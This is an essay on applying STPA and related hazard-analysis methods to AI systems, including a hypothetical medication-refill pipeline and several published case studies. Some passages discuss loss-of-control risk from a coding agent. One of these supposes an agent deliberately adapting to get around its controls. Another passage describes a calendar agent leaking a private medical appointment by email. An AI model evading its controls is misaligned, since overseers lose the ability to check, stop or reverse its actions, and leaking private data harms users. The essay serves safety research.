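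The chain is part of a loop that runs through the patient, and the summary is feedback in that loop. The approver's decision affects what the patient takes. The patient's reaction goes into the records, if somebody reports it, and the summariser passes the records on to the approver. The summariser therefore acts as a sensor, and its reading is true but misleading, like that of a wheel sensor that reads zero while the train slides along wet rails. Because the loop is slow, the first feedback about an allergy may be a patient in hospital, so the old allergy entry has to reach the approver before the decision.

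STPA also does not require every arrow to belong to a loop. A control structure can include information that is neither control nor feedback, such as messages between controllers at the same level. An analyst can start with just one controller, one control action and one controlled process, which here are the approver, the approval and the dispensing of the drug.

The objection therefore fails for the refill service, but is stronger for some other pipelines. Suppose one model translates a novel into French, a second improves the style and a third corrects the spelling. An analyst could call each draft a command to the next model, but would learn little more than by tracing how errors pass from one draft to the next.

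Security researchers have found a similar limit. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) uses a digital car key to compare an existing security version of STPA with a new version that follows the flow of data. The new version revealed more details about information security, while the existing version was better suited to security problems that affect safety.

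According to the USENIX article on the work of Google's engineers, their data-flow diagrams did not show what the whole system was meant to achieve or what each part was responsible for. Holthaus also counts data passed between programs as feedback. In the Ariane 5 accident, for example, a program received a number in a form that it misread. It makes sense to draw both diagrams for a pipeline, using the data-flow diagram to see where information can get lost and the control structure to see which losses matter.

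### What the approver knows and what comes back

Engineers can inspect the process model of the aircraft's brake controller. It records a few facts, such as whether the aircraft has landed and whether it is skidding, and they can trace each one to a sensor. In one of Leveson and Thomas's scenarios, the anti-skid system briefly reduces the wheel speed to zero. The controller wrongly registers that the aircraft has stopped, so it does not brake.

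Nobody can inspect the approver's picture of a patient in the same way. Part of it comes from the summary, which is in plain English, so an analyst can read it. Part comes from what the model learned about drugs in training, which no engineer can look up as a list of facts.

If a single large model read the records and made the decision, an allergy could not be lost in a separate summary. The model might still overlook the allergy, though, and there would be no summary to reveal the omission. Kroll and colleagues make the related point that treating any large model as a single component puts many components, inputs and human choices into one box, even though it may seem to reduce the interactions.

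A partial repair is to make the approver fill in a form before it decides. The form would include the drug, the dose, any known allergies and whether the allergy list is complete, with "unknown" as a possible answer that blocks approval. This replaces the hidden default of "no allergy" with an entry that a program can compare with the records. The approver might still not base its decision on what it wrote in the form.

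The people in the system need accurate models too. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the four conditions for control to AI and adds that a human controller needs a model of how the AI behaves. A pharmacist who knew that the summariser tends to drop old entries would look first at patients with long records instead of choosing approvals at random.

Feedback to earlier stages is also weak in the refill service. On the aircraft, the brake controller receives the wheel speeds throughout braking, and the pilots see a warning if it develops a fault. The refill service corrects a prescription when the pharmacist finds it was wrongly approved, but the summariser keeps dropping the same kind of entry. Dobbe distinguishes the feedback a controller uses in real time from audits, accident investigations and reporting systems, which people use to improve the design. Real-time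 feedback about allergies is hard to arrange, but the pharmacist could report each omission to the summariser's developers.

The developers could also run tests of their own, by sending ten invented patients with old allergies through the service. If the summariser omits 30% of such allergies, independently of one another, the chance that the test reveals at least one omission is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%.

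The pharmacist's random sample has a 45% chance and takes far more reading. The test does better because it targets the gap the analysis found, but for the same reason it would not reveal an omission nobody had thought of.

Dobbe also warns that human oversight can turn into rubber-stamping, with frontline workers blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. The pharmacist is in this position, since no other person reviews approvals and the pharmacist sees only 2% of them.

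### Specifications and stable behaviour

The brake controller's specification includes requirements that engineers can test, such as a maximum delay between landing and braking. The summariser may have only a one-sentence specification, such as "Summarise the patient's relevant history in half a page", which doesn't say whether to include old allergies. Engineers can fix this by writing down what every summary must contain. STPA helps them find these requirements, because reversing the unsafe action "provides a summary without the allergy when the records show one" gives the requirement that a summary include any allergy in the records.

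Dobbe attributes the lack of such requirements to what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". Software has few physical limits, so developers can keep adding to it until nobody understands what it should or should not do. Dobbe considers large language models the clearest case. A model that can summarise almost anything does not come with a list of what a medical summary must include.

A written requirement also has less effect on a model than on an ordinary program. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, observes that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Engineers can check that the brake controller meets a requirement by reading its code, or even by mathematical proof, but Khlaaf notes that many of these techniques do not carry over to machine learning. The summariser's developers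 can add "list every allergy" to its instructions, but they then have to test whether the summariser does so.

The summariser's behaviour is also less stable than the brake controller's. It may produce two different summaries of the same records, and its supplier may replace the model behind it, whereas the brake controller responds to the same inputs in the same way and its software changes only when somebody installs a new version.

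Random variation does little damage to the analysis, because the dangerous approval stays on STPA's list however rarely it happens. A change of model is more serious, because it can invalidate the evidence that a remedy works. If an update doubles the omitted allergies from 30 to 60, the average number in the pharmacist's sample rises only from 0.6 to 1.2, and there is still a 30% chance that the pharmacist sees none. The service should therefore use a fixed version of each model where it can, record which version handled each request, and repeat the test with the ten invented patients after every change.

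An analyst can also treat instability itself as a hazard. Tetteh and colleagues found that their tool's rules could change between runs, and that it could attribute two parts of the same analysis to different versions of a model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to advanced AI systems and proposes the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. A system's owners can meet this constraint only by reassessing the safeguards whenever the model changes.

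### A defined setting of use

STPA also relies on knowing where people will use a system. Engineers often call this setting an "operational design domain", a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system is designed to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) proposes a similar description for aircraft. It defines the setting by the ranges of operating conditions and the kinds of data that a machine-learning product could encounter, and uses these to work out what the model and the surrounding system must handle.

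Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models lack such a setting, so their risks can't be properly assessed. Whether a model's behaviour is dangerous depends on who uses it and for what. Khlaaf calls evaluating a general model's risk and safety "intractable" because the model has so many possible uses, each with its own risks. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by certifying a particular design against specific requirements, rather than vehicles in general. Khlaaf concludes that a model intended for several fields needs a separate assessment for each use.

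To structure these assessments, Khlaaf proposes describing each setting under five headings and looking for hazards in the combinations. The starting lists contain 17 fields of application, 8 kinds of people involved, 6 parts of the system through which harm could arise, 19 protected characteristics (such as age or race) and 7 kinds of asset. That makes

17 × 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 108,528

combinations. Fixing the field of application reduces the number to 6,384, which is still too many to examine one at a time, so the assessors would have to choose. A defined setting makes the work manageable only if it is much narrower than "human health".

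The refill service's owners could make its setting that narrow by limiting it to adults, 200 common drugs and records in one language, and sending every other request to a pharmacist. Khlaaf's argument is then a reason to run STPA on the service rather than on the models inside it. But limiting the service does not change how its supplier trained the models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) warn in *What's Your Context* that the way developers build general-purpose AI can be too complex for established safety methods, which assume a specific context. The owners can control which records reach the summariser, but they still have to test it to find out what it does with them.

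However, "intractable" is too strong for some hazards. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "downstream" safety, which engineers assess in a particular setting, from "upstream" safety, which concerns dangers not tied to any one application, such as a model explaining how to make bombs or evading human control. A developer can test whether a model gives bomb-making instructions without knowing whether it will be used in a pharmacy. Such a test cannot show that the model is safe to use in a pharmacy, so Khlaaf is right that each use needs its own assessment.

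*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a later paper by Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, applies the same standard to military AI. It argues that foundation models, large general models that others build on, should have to meet the established risk thresholds for safety-critical and defence systems, as any other component must.

### Dobbe's case for system safety

In a 2022 chapter, Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, argues more broadly that AI needs Leveson's approach. Dobbe writes that choices about the model alone can't make an AI system safe, and that the analysis must also cover the people who use the system, the people it affects, and the institutions around it.

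One of Dobbe's examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly on the basis of an automated risk classification. Many families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe finds that several conditions for control were missing. The system used illegitimate inputs, its goals included no safeguards, and it had no model of how a false accusation would affect a family. Dobbe thinks including the families in the process model would have exposed the need for a proper way to contest decisions. It might have, but this is an analysis in hindsight, and officials who could already see the harm might also have ignored it in a diagram.

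Dobbe (2025) points out in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that a system can be safe even if one of its components is unreliable. AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but crews can update them with measurements taken in flight, and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather. Similarly, the refill service's summariser could go on omitting 30 allergies in every 10,000 requests without harming anyone, as long as those allergies reached the approver by another route.

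The same paper concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, because people can state safety goals only for a whole system in its context. This goes further than the argument supports. No model is safe for every use, but a model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb is safer in that respect wherever people use it. Dobbe's advice to consider simpler models or other solutions for safety-critical work is more convincing, since engineers can analyse these more easily.

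In the 2022 chapter, Dobbe calls it naive to think that Leveson's methods transfer easily to AI systems, because the flexibility of these systems makes it hard to formulate process models and control structures for them. Dobbe has since helped to adapt STPA to AI development, in a method called PHASE. The chapter also suggests using the analysis to decide when not to use AI at all. In the refill service, for example, an ordinary program can check whether a drug is on a patient's allergy list, without a language model. Such a program can have a written specification and a process model that anyone can inspect, and it gives the same answer every time.

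## What STPA studies of AI systems have found

The refill service helps explain how STPA might handle a pipeline, but its flaw was put there deliberately. Researchers have also applied STPA to AI systems that exist or could easily be built, including an image generator, a medical alert, a calendar assistant and a delivery drone. These studies give a fair idea of which parts of STPA carry over to AI, but they contain much less evidence about models that pass outputs to one another.

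### Two filters and an image generator

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), one of the earliest studies, applied FMEA and STPA to a service that generates images from written prompts. Of the systems studied, this one is the closest to a pipeline. It has three models in sequence: an input filter that blocks prompts asking for adult content, a generator that produces 16 images for each remaining prompt, and an output filter that blocks adult images. The researchers based this typical design on published documents and interviews with eight people who had worked on such services. They also held workshops with 15 artists who use such services.

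They analysed three stages of the product's life with both methods:

| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Integrating the three models | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a film-maker | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals are not evidence that the methods are equally good. Shalaleh Rismani led all six analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each, so ideas from one could carry over to the next. The team also did not try to make the lists complete.

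The two methods differed more in the kinds of problem they found. For the training data, both showed that a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words coined by particular social groups. Only STPA showed that the ethics team might send its requirements to the product team too late. At the integration stage, FMEA identified faults in how the models worked, such as an input filter that rejects harmless prompts, while STPA identified faults in how people managed the models. For example, the product team tuned the generator without seeing the output filter's results.

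The choice of control actions explains this difference. The control structure for the integration stage contained two human teams and three models, and the researchers analysed six control actions. Two set the filters' thresholds, two created new filters, and two set the generator's parameters and limits. All six ran from a team to a model, and none ran between models. FMEA started from what each model does, so at this stage the study was partly comparing the models with their managers rather than comparing two methods.

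Studying the managers can still expose dangers in a pipeline. Suppose one engineer loosens the input filter because they expect the output filter to catch any bad images, while another loosens the output filter because they expect the input filter to have removed the bad prompts. Either change might be safe on its own. An analyst would find the danger of making both by including the other filter's setting in the context of each decision.

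But the six control actions do not cover what happens to a particular prompt. An innocent-sounding prompt might pass a filter that checks only words, and the generator might turn it into a kind of harmful image that the output filter does not look for, even if all three models work as specified. An analyst could have looked for such cases by writing "The input filter passes a prompt when the resulting image would be harmful." The refill service lost the allergy information in a similar handoff, so the study leaves open how well STPA deals with handoffs between components, the part of a pipeline that matters most here.

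Rismani and colleagues checked their findings against published research and news reports. Some hazards were already well known, and others seemed new. A predicted hazard that nobody has written about may be a discovery, or it may never happen. The researchers, none of whom had ten years' experience in safety engineering, acknowledge that such predictions are hard to validate and call the work a proof of concept.

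### Adapting the four steps

Several members of the team had already asked people in industry what they thought of the two methods. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with the participant for about ten minutes.

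Most participants liked having a structure, and many liked that STPA starts from what people stand to lose. But many expected the industry's culture and a lack of trained staff to hinder both methods. A product manager thought they were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would have to hire a new kind of employee. Participants also thought it would be hard to draw a control structure for the inside of a model, and questioned how either method would work for a general-purpose model with no defined use. One research scientist said it was already very difficult to get people in machine learning to write down a model of their entire system. These were first impressions from people with no training in either method. Only two of the 30 were engineers, although engineers would have to supply much of the detail for a control structure.

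Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried to resolve some of these doubts by working through three cases. The first was a Dutch system that uses a simple statistical model to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The second was a Canadian project in which a program learns by trial and error how much insulin to give a person with diabetes. The third was the image generator again, so it does not count as fresh evidence. They drew nine control diagrams, three for each system, and turned the lessons into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), which they have since revised:

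| Step | What carried over | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | The way of deriving hazards from losses | Losses include harms such as lost privacy or creativity, and the analysis covers how people develop and use a model |
| 2. Control structure | Controllers, control actions and feedback | A component can be a controller in one setting and a controlled process in another |
| 3. Unsafe control actions | Nearly everything | Whether an action is unsafe depends more often on its social setting |
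| 4. Loss scenarios | Missing feedback, wrong process models and malfunctions | A model's capabilities can outgrow the safeguards around it |

The sepsis alert shows that a component can switch roles. It is feedback if doctors may ignore it, since it then helps them decide. When the hospital requires them to act on it, the alert constrains what they do, which makes it a control action. The software and its output are the same in both cases, so the analyst has to learn the hospital's rules before drawing the diagram.

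The other two changes are less new than they look. Leveson and Thomas already let a system's stakeholders decide what counts as a loss, so an ordinary STPA could have included an artist's lost creativity. Rismani and colleagues describe capabilities that outgrow safeguards as a kind of scenario unique to AI, but Ariane 5 had much the same problem when it flew a new path with old navigation software. With AI, though, the change can be hard to notice, because a supplier can retrain a model without changing anything the hospital can see.

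PHASE gives two different answers about whether a handoff between models is a control action. Its guideline shows the information that collaborators pass to each other as horizontal arrows, and does not count these as control actions because they do not constrain anyone's behaviour. An analyst who followed this rule would skip the summary in the refill service when looking for unsafe control actions. Under the reasoning about the sepsis alert, the summary is much closer to a control action, because the approver has to rely on it. The second answer is more useful, since it would lead the analyst to ask what happens when the summary leaves something out.

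None of the three cases involved an AI agent. The researchers also tried the guideline with students in a graduate course and in workshops, and used the students' comments to improve it. They do not report whether different students found the same hazards.

### Who draws the diagram

The results of an STPA depend on what its analysts know and value, and Rismani and colleagues suggest having a deliberately diverse group do the analysis. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea on a Dutch city's software for deciding who is eligible for welfare benefits. The program applies written legal rules and was not trained on data, but caseworkers, like the users of many AI systems, have to decide whether to trust its recommendations.

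The team drew a first map of the system, mainly from the city's public register of algorithms. Six people then corrected and extended it in two three-hour workshops: two from the city, two from the municipal ombudsman's office, which handles citizens' complaints, and two from civil society organisations. City staff added the political bodies that commission and approve such software. The civil society staff added ways to complain and asked how the program worked. The ombudsman's staff added the least, and one of them remarked that their work was about people while the map was about systems.

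The team used these contributions in its hazard analysis. Someone from the ombudsman's office pointed out that the program might use out-of-date records. In one of the resulting scenarios, the program makes a wrong recommendation because its records are out of date, and a caseworker approves it, believing that the program simply applies the law. In another, the city deals with complaints one at a time and never notices that many have the same cause.

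de Troya and colleagues conclude that the participants helped them identify hazards that the public register alone would not have revealed. This is convincing as far as it goes, but the team had also interviewed city staff and read an internal assessment of the program's effect on people's rights. In that document, the answer to a question about error rates was that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. An experienced analyst with the same documents might have found some of the hazards without a workshop.

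Language models can also supply ideas that an analyst might not have. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to help analyse a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They listed 20 stakeholder groups, from hikers to local businesses, and 145 losses. From these they derived 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for under $2. They then merged similar hazards under human supervision, which left 50, still at least five times as many as Leveson and Thomas recommend.

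Some of the 50 are not hazards in Leveson and Thomas's sense. "System lacks a centralized dashboard", for example, describes the absence of a particular remedy. Others are useful, such as the system recommending a trail when conditions there are dangerous. The model also suggested 10 to 15 remedies per hazard, or at least 500 in total. The researchers had to choose, and they developed remedies for three hazards: poor personalisation, the missing dashboard, and users' inability to withdraw consent. They did not develop any for the dangerous trail recommendation, which could get a hiker killed. An analyst with a language model can make a long list with little effort, but choosing from the list then becomes a larger part of the work.

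In the third step, Hong and colleagues analysed one control action in detail, in which data scientists change the chatbot's model or instructions. As in the image study, people were controlling a model.

### From a hazard to a rule that a program can enforce

Hong and Kästner later worked on *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi et al., 2026), in which the model itself acts, as an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. It has tools to list events, change an event and send an email. The user enters a sensitive medical appointment for noon, when they already have a meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to three o'clock, the user agrees, and the agent's email to Bob reveals what the appointment is for.

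The agent leaked private information because it could read the information with one tool and send it out with another. Each tool worked, and nobody attacked the system. As is often the case with language models, whether the agent itself failed depends on its instructions, here on whether they covered privacy.

The researchers worked from the people involved to what those people value and could lose, and then to two requirements. Emails about an event must include only essential details and no private information, unless the user allows it. Whenever the agent changes an event, it must promptly tell everyone else who is attending. An agent can misunderstand either sentence, so they turned both into rules that software could check:

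| Requirement | Rule | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Keep private information out of emails | The details of an event are private to those attending it, and so is anything derived from them. No email may contain data that is private from its recipient | Where data may flow |
| Tell people about changes | After each change to an event, the agent must send one email to every attendee | The order in which the agent uses its tools |

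A separate program would intercept each use of a tool, so safety would not depend on the agent following instructions. The program could block an action, require one, allow one without asking, or ask the user to confirm. The tools would need to label their data, for example as public or private. The researchers propose adding these labels to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

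The researchers then described the agent, its tools and the labels in Alloy, a language for checking designs. Alloy's analyser searches every possible sequence of steps up to a chosen length for one that breaks a rule. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were not in force, but none when they were. Under the rules, the agent could still create an event, move it and notify people.

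This result is stronger than a test on a few examples, but the analyser checked a simplified description rather than a working agent, and the program that would intercept the tools did not exist yet. A private appointment labelled "public" would get through, as would data from a tool whose description was false. The search also covers only sequences of calls up to the chosen length. With three tools there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of ten calls, and a search limited to ten calls would miss a leak that needed an eleventh.

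It is hard to decide what counts as "derived". The agent moved the meeting because of the appointment, so even the new time of three o'clock derives from private information. If the program applied the first rule literally, it would block the email that the second rule requires. The researchers' design handles such cases by letting the user confirm certain information, or letting the system release it, at set points. Somebody still has to decide what is harmless enough to release, because the formal check cannot.

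Doshi and colleagues used STPA's reasoning from losses to requirements but describe no control structure or table of unsafe control actions. Their rules would still suit a pipeline, because they apply to what passes between its parts. In the refill service, a program could block the approver from running until it had received the patient's allergy list, though the approver might still ignore the list.

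### Controllers that learn

An agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for good results) may turn sensor readings directly into movements, with no separate navigation or steering parts for an analyst to draw in a control structure. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore replace the control structure with a list of the phases of the agent's task. They keep STPA's losses, hazards and four types of unsafe action, and look for loss scenarios by testing the agent in increasingly difficult conditions. They then use the results to guide further training.

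They tried this on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. They divided its task into flying to the area, avoiding obstacles, and landing, and reported results for avoiding obstacles. The drone had to get past a single tree in different winds:

| Wind speed | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, it succeeded 90% of the time. The researchers attribute most failures to swerves that were too weak or too strong.

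Even in still air (the top row), where the drone always reached its target, it flew within 25 centimetres of an obstacle. The tests measured these close passes because they were on the hazard list, and somebody who looked only at the success rate would have missed them.

Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. That conclusion is too strong, because the drone failed one flight in 20 in that wind and violated their own safety constraint even with no wind. Twenty flights are also a small sample. A drone that failed one flight in ten would still complete 20 in a row about 12% of the time, since 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. The researchers added more wind to the training and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but did not report whether these changes helped.

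It is unclear how much STPA contributed, because testing in strong wind does not require it and the study had no second team using ordinary tests. Giving up the control structure makes sense for a single learned controller whose internal workings nobody can interpret, but it would be a mistake in a pipeline, where an analyst can still see the separate models and the text passed between them.

### Three methods on one coding agent

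Aurelio Carlucci and three co-authors compared STPA with two related methods in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They studied an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They used public documents to invent a typical company and asked how its staff could lose the ability to check, stop or reverse the agent's actions.

Each method started from a different question:

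| Method | Question | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) | Is the published plan for controlling the system complete? | The documents name someone who can expand an AI system's use, but nobody who can reduce it |
| STPA | How could a control action be unsafe? | Someone gives the right command to stop the agent, but too late |
| FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) | How could ordinary variation add up to harm although nothing fails? | A reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code, and then checks the code less independently |

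STECA's findings concern only what companies have published, and a company may well have given someone the power to reduce an AI system's use without saying so. STPA needed little adaptation and was good at exposing delays, while FRAM was better at exposing gradual change. In one FRAM pattern, people come to judge an agent's later work by its earlier code and tests, so any bias in them becomes harder to notice.

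FRAM describes work as a set of activities, each with an output that can serve as an input, a resource or a constraint for another. This avoids a difficulty that STPA has with pipelines, where the analyst has to decide whether something like the summary in the refill service is a command. In FRAM, the summary could be the output of one activity and the input of the next. The analyst would then ask what happens when the summary is a little shorter than usual, the approver more trusting and the checker quicker, all within normal limits.

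The researchers had to drop FRAM's assumption that technology varies little compared with people. That assumption is reasonable for a pump, but an AI agent can respond differently to the same request, and its behaviour can change suddenly with a new version. They treated the agent's behaviour as variable and suggest extending FRAM to cover components that are neither ordinary machines nor people.

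Another FRAM assumption, that variation comes from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions, is harder to drop. It would not hold for an agent that deliberately adapted its behaviour to get around its controls, because the agent's deviations would no longer be ordinary variation and would occur where the controls were weakest. STPA does not depend on good intentions, since an unsafe control action is unsafe whatever the motive behind it, but the analyst still has to think of the deliberate scenario in the fourth step.

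Carlucci and colleagues ran the three methods in parallel, so they could not measure how much each would add if run after the others. They recommend that future analysts start with STECA and finish with FRAM. They also used language models to suggest scenarios, and they expect that other analysts would draw different control structures from the same documents. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, which public documents rarely describe. Unusually, they also report ideas that failed, including one FRAM pattern that turned out to be unrealistic and another that was ordinary software maintenance.

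### Evidence that the hazards are real

The studies differ in what they analysed and in how they checked the results:

| System | Main actions analysed | Check on the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Image generator with two filters | Teams set up the models | Comparison with published reports |
| The three PHASE cases | Teams develop the models, and people or devices act on the results | Comparison with published research and experts' opinions |
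| Welfare software | Caseworkers and officials respond to its recommendations | Workshops and internal documents |
| Trail chatbot | Data scientists change the model | None reported |
| Calendar agent | The agent uses its tools | Formal check of a simplified design |
| Delivery drone | The drone avoids obstacles | Simulated flights |
| Coding agent | Staff oversee the agent | None in a real company |

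None of these studies examined in detail a control action by one AI model on another. Tetteh and colleagues came fairly close when they analysed their own hazard-analysis tool, but in that tool an ordinary program checks the language model's output. The studies of the calendar agent and the drone at least show that STPA's categories can describe a model's actions as well as those of its managers.

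Most of the studies are demonstrations by the people who proposed the adaptation or chose the example. They show that an analyst can complete the steps and get a plausible list of hazards, but not how many hazards the analyst missed, because nobody had an independent list to compare with. The formal check tested whether a set of rules prevents a leak, and the simulated flights tested whether a drone avoids a tree. Neither tested whether the list of hazards was complete. None of the researchers reports checking later which of the predicted problems occurred.

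Such a test should be easier for AI services than for the industries where STPA began. A nuclear plant may run for decades without an accident to compare with the predictions, but a service that handles 10,000 requests a month will probably make some mistakes in its first few weeks. Before the launch, one team could analyse the service with STPA and another with FMEA, and both could seal their lists of predictions. After a year, someone who did not know which method produced which list could compare both with the recorded mistakes. Most of these mistakes would be minor, so the result would be less informative about rare disasters.
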